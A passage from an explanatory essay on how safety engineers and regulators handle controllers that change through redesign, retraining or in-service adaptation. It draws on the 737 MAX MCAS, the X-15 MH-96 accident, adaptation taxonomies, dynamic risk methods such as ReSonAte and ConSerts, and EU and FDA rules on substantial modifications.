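The redesign made each MCAS movement of the stabilizer about four times as large and removed the load factor check. Under the original design, a false angle of attack reading alone would not have triggered MCAS in gentle flight, because the load factor would have been too low. After the redesign, one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing had already built a version with more safeguards for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick.

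Boeing's engineers discussed the danger. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his own adjustments, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A review meeting that month concluded that MCAS had a small effect compared with other systems that would react to the same fault, and that no redesign was needed.

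The severity class was still too low to require a second sensor in June 2018, more than two years after the redesign, according to a version of Boeing's requirements that the committee cites. An FAA spokesman, quoted in AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*, said the change had not led to a new safety assessment because the agency considered faster cruising the most critical part of a flight, and the change did not affect it. An international panel of regulators found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and preliminary safety assessment to describe the new low-speed function. Boeing says it told regulators about the change many times, and that FAA staff saw the expanded function during test flights. Both accounts can be true, because regulators can know about a new function without anyone checking whether its old severity class still fits.

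Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false angle of attack reading triggered MCAS, which activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight while the pilots tried to counter it. The FAA later listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the authority of MCAS over the stabilizer among the safety issues that Boeing had to correct. Boeing's analysis had worked upwards from failed parts. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that the board also asked for an analysis that worked down from the whole aircraft, to confirm that Boeing had covered the important combinations of failures.

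The redesign of MCAS should have been relatively easy to catch, because Boeing had documented the increase in the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A change made by retraining a network is harder to catch, because retraining can alter millions of parameters at once and none of them is labelled as setting how far the arm reaches in front of the robot.

### A rocket plane that adjusted its own controls

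A controller can also change its behaviour during a single flight. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive control system, the MH-96, which adjusted its own settings in flight. The MH-96 was not a neural network, and engineers had written its adjustment rule by hand, but it could respond differently to the same motion from one minute to the next.

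The MH-96 moved the tail surfaces to counter unwanted rotation. Its gain determined how far they moved for a given rate of rotation. With a gain of 0.2, a rotation of 10 degrees per second would move a surface 2 degrees, and with a gain of 0.8, 8 degrees. In thin air, where the tail has little effect, the aircraft needs a high gain. In dense air, the same gain makes the tail overcorrect, so the aircraft swings back and forth.

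According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) describes this as operating "at the cusp of dynamic instability".

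Engineers could design the adaptive system without accurate aerodynamic data, and it coped well with changes to the aircraft. NASA considered the X-15 that had it better than the other two for flights out of the atmosphere. Its electronics were duplicated, and pilots generally didn't notice when a component failed.

The system's weaknesses came from the way it adjusted its own gain. Electrical noise and sharp movements of the control stick could drive the gain too low, and during re-entry it could stay high for too long as the air thickened. The tail surfaces could move no faster than about 26 degrees per second, so at high gain the system could command faster movement than was possible. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and on two flights the pitch commands used up all the available movement, leaving the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

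On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15 to about 266,000 feet, a flight that Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | An experiment's motor starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports malfunction lights for the computer and instruments |
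| 2 min 21 s | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2 min 58 s | He switches to manual control of the small rocket jets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 3 min 18 s | Ground control tells him he is in "real good shape" |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an upside-down dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The adaptive system starts swinging the tail surfaces between their limits at full speed |
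| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams died in the accident. According to a short NASA account, the adaptive system caused the final oscillation. Barshi and colleagues agree that this oscillation tore the aircraft apart, but they conclude that the electrical disturbance set off the accident. Managers did not consider the experiment critical to the flight, so they had not required testing under flight conditions before installation.

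Several other things made the situation worse. Adams's main instrument had two display modes, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the other mode. His workload was very high, and evidence suggests that he forgot to turn off the adaptive system when he switched to manual control. Ground control had signs of trouble from the first minute but let the flight continue. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft very likely could have recovered if ground control had called off the mission.

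Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft, Sometimes the Rocket* reports that investigators considered vertigo a contributing factor. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation, and found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

The accident involved a shared cause that someone counting separate actuators could miss. The X-15 had tail surfaces for dense air and rocket jets for thin air, but the adaptive system switched on the jets based on its gain. Anything that lowered the gain could therefore weaken the tail's response and turn off the jets. NASA describes a flight on which electrical noise degraded the system so badly that the pilot switched to the manual jets. Duplicate electronics offer little protection when the same disturbance reaches both sets.

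*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal flight accident in aerospace involving an adaptive control system. One accident with so many causes can't show how dangerous such systems are in general. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the accident in simulation and used its lessons to develop an adaptive controller that they describe as provably correct. Correctness is easier to prove for a system that adjusts a few gains than for a neural network with millions of parameters.

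### Learned controllers that change in service

A learned controller can change in service in two main ways. Developers can retrain it and send the new version to every machine, or the controller can keep learning on the machine itself. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, treats adaptation after deployment as a normal stage of such a machine's life cycle. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper covering the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, argues that current rules for robots are poorly suited to continuous learning because it challenges existing methods of safety testing.

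Retraining can damage behaviour that the developers never meant to change. A network uses many of the same parameters for different skills, so adjusting them to improve one skill can make another worse. Researchers call the severe form of this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce the risk by adding old examples to the new training data, but only for situations they remember to include.

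Retraining can raise a robot's average test score while making the robot more dangerous. Suppose a test has 9,000 runs with doors and 1,000 in which a person steps in front of the robot. Retraining raises the success rate with doors from 95 to 98 per cent, which adds 270 successes, but it also raises the number of collisions with people from 1 to 10, which removes 9. The robot now succeeds in 261 more runs overall, so its average score rises.

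A separate test for each dangerous situation would reveal this, but smaller changes are hard to detect. Suppose the old network fails to stop in 1 run in 1,000 and the new one in 2 in 1,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the team would need about 23,500 runs with each version. If the rates were 1 and 2 in a million, it would need about 23.5 million with each.

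Frequent updates also limit how much evidence a fleet can collect about any one version. If 1,000 robots run non-stop for a month without a dangerous mistake, they accumulate 720,000 hours. This is enough to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the controller makes no more than about one dangerous mistake per 240,000 hours. When the developers replace the network, the count starts again. With monthly updates, this fleet could never demonstrate a rate as low as one dangerous mistake per million hours by this method, although it could do so in about four months if the controller stayed unchanged.

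Discarding all the old evidence after an update may be too strict. If the update changes only how the robot approaches doors, much of the evidence about open aisles should still apply. But the developers would have to show that the robot's behaviour in open aisles has not changed, and they can't do this by comparing the old and new parameters. With handwritten software, an engineer can at least see which lines changed and trace which functions use them.

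An over-the-air update can give a whole fleet the same new weakness in one night. If each robot kept learning separately, they would probably make different mistakes, so fewer might fail in the same situation. But the safety team would then have to assess 1,000 different controllers.

The Uber and Cruise crashes described earlier are not evidence that updates cause accidents, because neither the NTSB in its findings nor Cruise in its recall notice said that an update had made a safe behaviour unsafe.

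### Does severity belong to the event?

A defender of fixed assignments could object that severity depends on the event, not on the controller. Killing a pedestrian is catastrophic whether a person, a handwritten program or a neural network is driving, so retraining the network should not change how events are ranked by severity.

This is correct as far as the ranking goes, but the assignment also records which events each actuator can cause. Let *E*(*a*) be the set of events that a failure mode *a* can cause, and let N(*e*) be the fault tolerance number for event *e*. The requirement is then

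N(*a*) = the largest N(*e*) for any *e* in *E*(*a*)

Retraining does not change N(*e*), but it can add events to *E*(*a*). Before the retraining, the set for "arm does not act when needed" contained only "blocks an aisle". Afterwards, it also contained "strikes a person", which raised the requirement from 0 to 2.

Engineers can prevent this by including every event that the actuator could physically cause, whatever the network commands. Suppose the fire door takes a push of 60 N to open, and a mechanical clutch in the arm slips at 40 N. Training cannot then enable the arm to open the door, so the entry can stay at 0. This holds only if the limit is outside the network's control and the surroundings stay the same. If a caretaker fits a weaker spring to the door, 40 N may be enough to open it.

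The defence therefore works well for the table of requirements when the actuators' authority and surroundings are fixed. The 737 MAX didn't meet the first condition, because a redesign gave MCAS more authority. A crash was catastrophic before and after the redesign, but the added authority meant that MCAS failures needed a new assessment. On the X-15, the tail surfaces kept the same limits on speed and travel, but the air around them changed within seconds. An engineer who had assumed the worst possible tail movements in dense air could have identified the danger without predicting the controller's gain.

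The falling crate is harder to classify. A defender could say that "drops a crate on the floor" and "drops a crate on someone four metres below" are different events, each with a fixed severity. That preserves the principle, but the original list contained only "dropping a load". Defining events more precisely makes each severity class more stable, but engineers then have to think of more events in advance. A robot that can open doors also reaches new places, so its surroundings can change even if the building stays the same.

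A change of behaviour is more likely to invalidate a rating that includes exposure than a ranking based on severity alone. The driverless town car discussed earlier had an ASIL B rating for sudden steering at high speed because it spent less than 1 per cent of its time on fast roads. If retraining led it to spend a third of its time on the ring road, the rating would rise to ASIL D, even though the severity of a crash at that speed and the car's physical capabilities would be the same.

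The argument about severity also does not address guards that have stopped working as intended. When the robot's arm blocks both scanners, hitting a person is as severe as before and still requires N = 2, but the robot no longer meets that requirement. Fixed actuator authority would help only if it also kept the arm out of the scanners' view, for example with a mechanical stop.

Rating an actuator by everything it could do can be expensive. Yang and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, alleged that its robots could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. If that is true, an assignment based on the robot's strength would have to treat an unintended arm movement near people as catastrophic, even if the current network only folds laundry. A company could save some money by rating the robot only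 for folding laundry, but it would then have to check after every retraining whether the robot had started doing anything else.

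## Freezing, limiting or recomputing when the controller changes

The warehouse robot's developers plan to retrain its network again next month. The safety team could freeze each version of the controller and reassess the robot before the next version goes into service. It could instead set limits in advance and let the controller change within them, or have the robot recalculate its risk and required protection as it works. Regulators mostly favour freezing or fixed limits.

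### Freezing each version

Test results describe the version of the controller that engineers tested. If the controller is frozen, a reviewer knows which parameters the team approved, and an investigator can replay an accident on the same network. Hours of safe operation keep adding up instead of starting again with each update. A robot with a frozen controller also can't learn to push open a fire door during a night shift when no engineer is watching.

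Before releasing a new version, the team has to check whether the old assignment still fits. It could run both versions through the same recorded and simulated situations and compare how far the arm reaches, how fast the robot moves, where it goes and what it touches. This would reveal the robot's outstretched arm, and the team could then recheck the stopping distance and the scanners' view. The comparison will miss any new behavior that none of the test situations triggers.

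Freezing also preserves known flaws. Suppose 1,000 robots run non-stop, and their network makes one dangerous mistake per 100,000 robot-hours. The developers write a fix, but the reassessment takes 90 days before the robots can use it. In that time the fleet runs for 2.16 million robot-hours and makes about 22 more dangerous mistakes. The company can reduce the danger by slowing the robots down while it waits, but a slow approval process still reduces safety.

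A frozen controller can become outdated too, because its surroundings change. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe a parcel robot that navigates by detecting the edges of pavements. If the city paints some edges bright red to keep cars from stopping there, the robot may no longer detect them and could drive into traffic. The earlier tests don't cover the repainted street, even though the controller hasn't changed.

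### Four types of adaptation

Diemert and Weber classify the ways a machine can change itself. They divide the machine into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which monitors the managed system and changes its settings. For each kind of change, they list what developers must show in the safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the machine is safe enough for its intended use.

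The running example is a water heater that adjusts its own controller so that the water reaches a new temperature within a minute. The hazard is water leaving the heater at above 90 °C for more than two seconds.

| Type | What can change | What developers must show | Water heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that affects safety | The changes cannot interfere with the safety functions | A separate device cuts the power and closes a valve if the water gets too hot |
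| I | Settings from a set that is safe in all permitted conditions | Every setting is safe, the software uses no others, and switching is safe | Ten settings that engineers have analysed and simulated |
| II | Settings from a set in which each is safe only in certain conditions | The conditions hold when the software applies a setting, and the machine can cope if they stop holding | A fast-reacting setting for cold, fast-flowing water |
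| III | Settings that nobody defined in advance | The method for checking new settings is suitable, and the software rejects settings it finds unsafe and responds to warning signs | A neural network that the heater retrains and tests in simulation |

Type II allows better performance than Type I, but the heater depends on its measurements of the water. The heater needs about 40 kW to heat 10 litres a minute from 2 °C to 60 °C. If the flow halved and the power stayed the same, the heater would eventually warm the water by 116 °C instead of 58 °C, so the controller has to cut the power before the water passes 90 °C. With a setting that engineers have checked only for fast-flowing water, the controller may not cut the power in time.

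In the Type III heater, the managing system can change the network's parameters and its number of layers. It tests each candidate network in a set of simulated situations and installs only those that pass. It also measures how long the water stays within 5 per cent of the 90 °C limit, and resets the controller if the total exceeds a threshold, such as 60 seconds in the past hour. This protects against problems that build up slowly, but not against a new network that heats the water from 80 °C to 95 °C in a few seconds, because the hazard occurs long before the total reaches 60 seconds.

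Diemert and Weber accept that some uncertainty about a Type III change will remain because the automatic checks are imperfect. They recommend deploying such a machine only after rigorous design work, and then monitoring it closely. This approach may be acceptable for a heater with a separate cut-off, but it is harder to defend when a fault could kill a pedestrian before anyone notices it.

A machine's type depends on which settings it can adopt, not on whether it uses machine learning. If a network only chooses among ten settings that are always safe, a bad choice may waste energy but can't overheat the water, so the change is Type I. If the network creates new settings, the change is Type III. A network with fixed parameters and no other settings to switch to does not adapt, however it was trained.

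Diemert and Weber suggest that regulators could use the types to measure how uncertain a machine's safety is, alongside existing grades such as ASIL. Severity would still need to be assessed separately, since a Type III change to a toy may matter less than a Type I change to a lorry's brakes. Their only example of the taxonomy is the water heater, and they say they would probably recommend the separate cut-off for a real one.

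### Hazards in the software that makes the changes

Most methods for analysing the hazards of self-adapting machines assume that the managing system carries out its changes correctly, so they leave a good deal of complicated software out of the analysis. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) extended STPA to include this software.

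The extended method keeps the four steps of STPA and adds a standard diagram of the managing system, which shows how it collects data, analyses them, plans a change and carries it out. Analysts then classify each adaptation by type, and the type determines which extra dangers they have to consider:

- For Type 0, the managing system may interfere with the controller by accident, for example by requesting data so often that the controller runs short of processing time.
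- For Type I, it may apply a setting that is not in the approved set, perhaps because the stored copy of the set has become corrupted.
- For Type II, it may apply an approved setting in the wrong conditions because its data are late or inaccurate.
- For Type III, it may also fail to switch to a safe configuration in time, or pursue goals that are out of date or conflict with each other.

The warehouse robot could have the Type II problem if its software allowed a higher speed in empty aisles. The speed and the rule might both be correct, but if the information about the aisle were three seconds old, a person could have walked into the aisle since then. At 2 m/s, the robot would have travelled 6 m in that time.

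Diemert and Weber tried the method on three systems from the research literature.

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Protective measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Wireless security sensors | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

In one scenario for the underwater vehicle, a sensor starts measuring more slowly. The managing system detects this, but its model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so it sets a speed too high for the sensor. The vehicle then records inaccurate data, a harm caused by the attempt to adapt to a minor fault.

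The trial shows that analysts can apply the method to different kinds of machine. Diemert and Weber did all three analyses themselves and did not compare the results with ordinary STPA, so the numbers don't show whether the extension finds more of the real hazards. They also recorded only one or two scenarios for each unsafe control action.

### Letting the controller change within limits

With fixed limits, the safety team does not have to predict what the network will learn. The team approves the limits once, and the developers can then retrain as often as they like. If the limits cover every hazard, all changes that stay within them are Type 0.

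Covering every hazard with limits is difficult. Limits on speed and force, for example, would not keep the robot's arm out of the scanners' view. Each limit also rules out some useful behaviour. A slipping clutch in the arm would prevent the robot from opening the fire door, which its owner wants it to do.

NASA limited the output of a learning controller it tested on a modified F-15 fighter in the 2000s. A neural network adjusted itself in flight and added corrections to the commands of a conventional control system. Its corrections could vary freely within a narrow band, and the band could move only slowly. If the network kept producing corrections outside the band, the software switched it off. The pilot could also switch it off and fly on the conventional system alone.

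To test how the network adapted, the team simulated a failure that left one of the horizontal tail surfaces stuck in place. Test pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, both with and without the network's help. NASA reported that the network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but that in roll the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's movements get out of step and reinforce each other.

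The limits were meant to stop the network from making a sudden large correction. They couldn't guarantee that many small corrections would combine well with the pilot's own, much as the X-15's adaptive system could control the aircraft poorly while its tail surfaces stayed within their mechanical limits. The flights therefore support using limits to keep an experiment recoverable when a skilled pilot and a conventional controller are ready to take over, but they provide much less support for letting a controller learn within limits on a machine that has neither.

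### Recalculating the risk

Fixed limits have to suit the worst conditions the machine could meet. A warehouse robot, for example, may have to move slowly at night, when the aisles are empty, because they are crowded at noon. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, argue that machines could perform better if they assessed their current surroundings and their own condition instead. Many things designers can't know in advance, such as the weather or the health of a sensor, can be measured once the machine is running.

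Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, developed a way to do this and tested it on a simulated driverless car. Engineers first draw a bow-tie diagram, which shows how ordinary events can lead to harm and what can stop them. The car's diagram has five parts:

- Threats: a pedestrian crosses the road, or another vehicle is in the way.
- First barrier: the neural network that plans the car's path slows it down.
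- Loss of control: the car approaches the obstacle too fast.
- Second barrier: emergency braking, which uses radar.
- Harm: a collision, which the team classed as catastrophic.

Let *r* be how often threats occur, *p*₁ the probability that the network copes with one, and *p*₂ the probability that emergency braking prevents the collision if the network does not. Then

*collision rate* = *r* × (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂)

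Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets two threats a minute, the network handles 90 per cent of them (*p*₁), and braking prevents 80 per cent of the remaining collisions (*p*₂). The expected rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.04 collisions a minute. If a blurred camera reduces *p*₁ to 60 per cent and rain reduces *p*₂ to 50 per cent, the rate rises tenfold to 0.4. The chance of at least one collision in the next minute is then 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 33 per cent.

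The car obtains the current values of *p*₁ and *p*₂ from its monitors. In the test system, *p*₁ depended on seven readings. Six came from detectors that checked each of the three cameras for blur or blockage, and the seventh came from a monitor that measured how unusual the camera images were compared with its training images. The value of *p*₂ fell as rain increased and fell to zero if the radar failed.

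Engineers work out these relationships before the car enters service, by running simulations in which only one threat can occur. Hartsell and colleagues used 300 runs to find how well the network coped with other vehicles. For a yes-or-no reading such as camera blur, they estimated

*p* = 1 − (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of runs with that reading and *k* the number in which the barrier failed. If it failed in 11 of 48 runs, *p* would be 0.76. If it never failed in 48 runs, *p* would be 0.98 instead of 1, which avoids claiming that a barrier is perfect after a short test.

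Engineers set a maximum acceptable rate for each severity class. If the estimated rate for a class exceeds its maximum, the car can carry out a contingency plan, such as stopping.

### How well the estimates worked

Hartsell and colleagues compared the estimated collision rates with those in 608 simulated drives in different weather and with various camera problems. The estimated and actual rates rose together, although the method tended to overestimate rates above one collision a minute. In one drive, the team made the images much brighter after 27 seconds, and the car crashed at 38 seconds.

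The recalculated rates also fitted the results better than a single fixed rate did, with a log-likelihood higher by 30.9. On average over the 608 drives, they made each observed result about 5 per cent more probable. That improvement is small, but the fixed rate had an advantage in the comparison because the team had calculated it afterwards from the actual number of collisions.

The simulated cars had about 0.83 collisions a minute, or 50 an hour. With so many crashes, a few hundred drives are enough to measure how well each barrier works. A car fit for public roads would crash only in rare combinations of circumstances, and random simulations would seldom include them. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest searching for such combinations in future work.

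The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthened each cycle of the car's software from 24 to 217 milliseconds and raised the use of graphics memory from 47 to 87 per cent. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3 m during the longer cycle, up from 0.3 m. The team ran the software on a powerful desktop computer with four graphics processors, so a car with less computing power might need simpler monitors.

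Hartsell and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. When one of its six thrusters lost power, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle then redistributed the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. The team describes these results as preliminary.

The formula assumes that the barriers share no failure modes. Engineers can account for rain that weakens both the network and the radar by making both probabilities depend on the measured rain. But the estimate will be too low if an unmonitored factor affects both barriers.

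ReSonAte would also have missed the warehouse robot's new behavior. It recalculates how likely the listed harms are but doesn't change the diagram or the severity classes, so monitor readings can't add a swinging fire door that the engineers left out of the diagram. Retraining the network also makes the old values of *p*₁ unreliable, so the engineers would have to repeat the simulations. The method therefore suits a frozen controller in changing conditions better than a controller that changes itself. As future work, Hartsell and colleagues list updating the probabilities from operating data and estimating severity while the machine runs.

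Few self-adapting systems account for risk when choosing what to change. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, finds that most methods are based only on the expected benefit of a change, and some also on its cost. Recalculating fault tolerance requirements in service is therefore still more a research proposal than an established practice.

### Safety contracts that take effect at run time

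A simpler approach is to work out the possible requirements in advance and let the machine select the one that applies. Schneider and colleagues describe conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, which list guarantees and the conditions for each. Safety experts or an authorized body check the certificates before the machine enters service. The machine then only has to determine which conditions hold.

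One example is a baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler may also use a third company's sensor to find the rows of cut hay. Its manufacturer can't know in advance which tractor a farmer will connect, or how well that tractor prevents unwanted steering. With ConSerts, the tractor and the sensor each report what they can guarantee, and the baler's software combines these guarantees and sets a speed limit to match. The baler's manufacturer is responsible for the safety of the whole combination while the machines work together.

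The warehouse robot could have a contract like this, assuming that its arm is folded and locked and its drive force limited:

| Condition | Maximum speed | Collision class | Required N |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ways to detect a person and stop are working | 2 m/s | Catastrophic | 2 |
| One has failed, and the speed limiter is working | 0.3 m/s | Marginal | 0 |
| The speed limiter has failed | Robot stays still | None | None |

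When a scanner breaks, the robot no longer has N = 2 at 2 m/s. It slows down, which puts a collision in a less severe class, where N = 0 is enough. The robot has in effect changed its own requirement, but only to one engineers approved beforehand. In Diemert and Weber's terms, this is a Type II change.

The contract can't protect against a situation nobody foresaw. For example, the retrained robot might report that both scanners are working while its arm blocks their view. The condition should therefore be that the scanners can see the floor in front of the robot, which is harder to check than whether they have power.

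### How dependable the monitor has to be

A monitor that decides how much protection a machine needs can cause an accident. If it wrongly classifies an aisle as empty, the robot speeds up and may kill someone. Under the rule used for the warehouse robot, the failure mode "monitor underestimates the risk" then requires N = 2, the same as the collision, so the hardest requirement seems to have moved from the controller to the monitor.

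The rating a monitor needs depends on what it is allowed to do. Suppose the robot's fixed limits are safe in the worst conditions, and the monitor can only slow the robot down further. If the monitor misses a danger, the fixed limits still provide protection, so the monitor doesn't need to count towards N. It does need an entry for stopping the robot unnecessarily. But if the monitor can raise the speed limit from 0.3 to 2 m/s, its mistake removes protection that people depend on, so it needs the full rating.

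The objection is therefore strongest where recalculation offers the most benefit, which is in letting machines go faster when conditions are good. Schneider and colleagues partly concede the point. They expect some risk assessment to use AI, and regard it as an open question whether engineers can make such models as dependable as conventional software. As in a nuclear power station, their solution relies on a simple, conventional last layer for safety, so the machine can go only as fast as that layer can handle.

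ConSerts are easier to make dependable because they consist of simple yes-or-no logic, which engineers can check with ordinary methods. But their inputs have to be equally dependable. In Hartsell and colleagues' car, the monitor for unusual images had an F1 score of 98 per cent for detecting excessive brightness. This score combines the share of real problems a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the monitor would miss 2 problems in 100. For a safety function needed only occasionally, that failure probability would meet only SIL 1, the lowest level. The test also covered just one kind of problem.

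### The European Union's rules for machinery

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers warehouse robots and most other industrial machines. It excludes cars, aircraft and many household appliances, which have their own rules. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. A correction moved the date from 14 January, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

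Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in.

The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk. A learning network that triggers the warehouse robot's brake falls into one of the categories that require independent assessment, but one that only drives the robot while conventional scanners provide the protection normally would not. A manufacturer that does not rely on the network for safety may therefore also avoid that assessment.

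The European Commission must consider both the probability and the severity of harm when deciding which types of machine belong on the list. It considers how many people could be hurt, how often they are exposed, whether they can avoid the harm and whether the harm is reversible. A machine with a serious potential risk may require independent assessment because the methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain. Like the car standard, EU law weighs probability, but it treats uncertainty about the risk as a reason for more scrutiny.

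### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour in technical terms. On a narrow reading, behaviour is self-evolving only if it continues to change in service, so a network trained in the laboratory to recognize people and then frozen would not count. On a broad reading, the same network would count because its behaviour evolved through training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Intertek warns that the term covers much more than many technologists might assume.

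The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving" better. It also fits the rule that a manufacturer's risk assessment must consider how a self-evolving machine will behave after it goes on sale, especially where it will move and what tasks it will do. That requirement would add little for a machine that can't change. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, describes this rule along with a duty to store data whenever safety software makes a decision.

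The broad reading fits the danger better. A frozen network can fail to recognize a person just as a learning one can, and it is just as hard for a manufacturer to show that it won't. Under the narrow reading, freezing a person detector could exempt it from compulsory independent assessment without making it better at detecting people. Until a court or official guidance settles the question, a cautious manufacturer would have the frozen detector independently assessed.

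### When an update counts as a substantial modification

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine already on the market is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

- someone makes it by physical or digital means;
- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk;
- it makes it necessary either to add guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or to take further measures for stability or mechanical strength.

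Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer, including a new conformity assessment.

Suppose the warehouse's owner hires a software company to teach the robot to open doors. The retraining is digital, the manufacturer did not plan it, and the fire door is a new hazard. The retraining is a substantial modification if the robot now needs an extra scanner connected to its safety controls, but probably isn't if a sign on the door is enough.

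The result may differ if the manufacturer planned the retraining from the beginning, because a planned change isn't a substantial modification, even if it creates a hazard. The manufacturer should have included that hazard in the original risk assessment. Manufacturers therefore benefit from setting out future changes in advance, but if the plan is as vague as "improve performance", they could make a change that nobody has properly assessed.

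Manufacturers also do not yet have official standards for the Regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards for now, and to take account of the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

### Approving changes in advance

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals more directly with systems that keep learning. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

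Since July 2026, this rule no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the EU's aviation law, entered into force on 27 July, as ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports. It moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's first annex to Section B, which already covered cars and aircraft. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this exempts machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems, so that manufacturers should not need a separate assessment under each law.

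According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation. It could use this power to introduce a similar rule on changes determined in advance. For now, the maker of a warehouse robot has to rely on the definition of a substantial modification.

The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. According to its recitals, an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if the provider intends it only for automation or better performance. This resembles the engineers' distinction between a controller and its guard. However, the provider's intention doesn't determine how much harm a controller can do. A network intended only to automate driving can still steer a car into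 someone if no guard stops it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain tumour-detection software to also work with images from another brand of scanner, if the software passes the agreed tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

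A plan like this would suit the warehouse robot only if it limited the robot's behaviour as well as the training process. The developers could use approved data, pass every agreed test and still produce a robot that opens fire doors. The plan would therefore need to state where the robot may go, how far its arm may reach while driving, how hard it may push and which objects it may touch. A new version that exceeded any of these limits would need a new assignment.

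European aviation is stricter. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze, but not those that keep learning in flight. An airline could collect data on every flight for the next version, but the network in the aircraft would stay the same until that version was approved.
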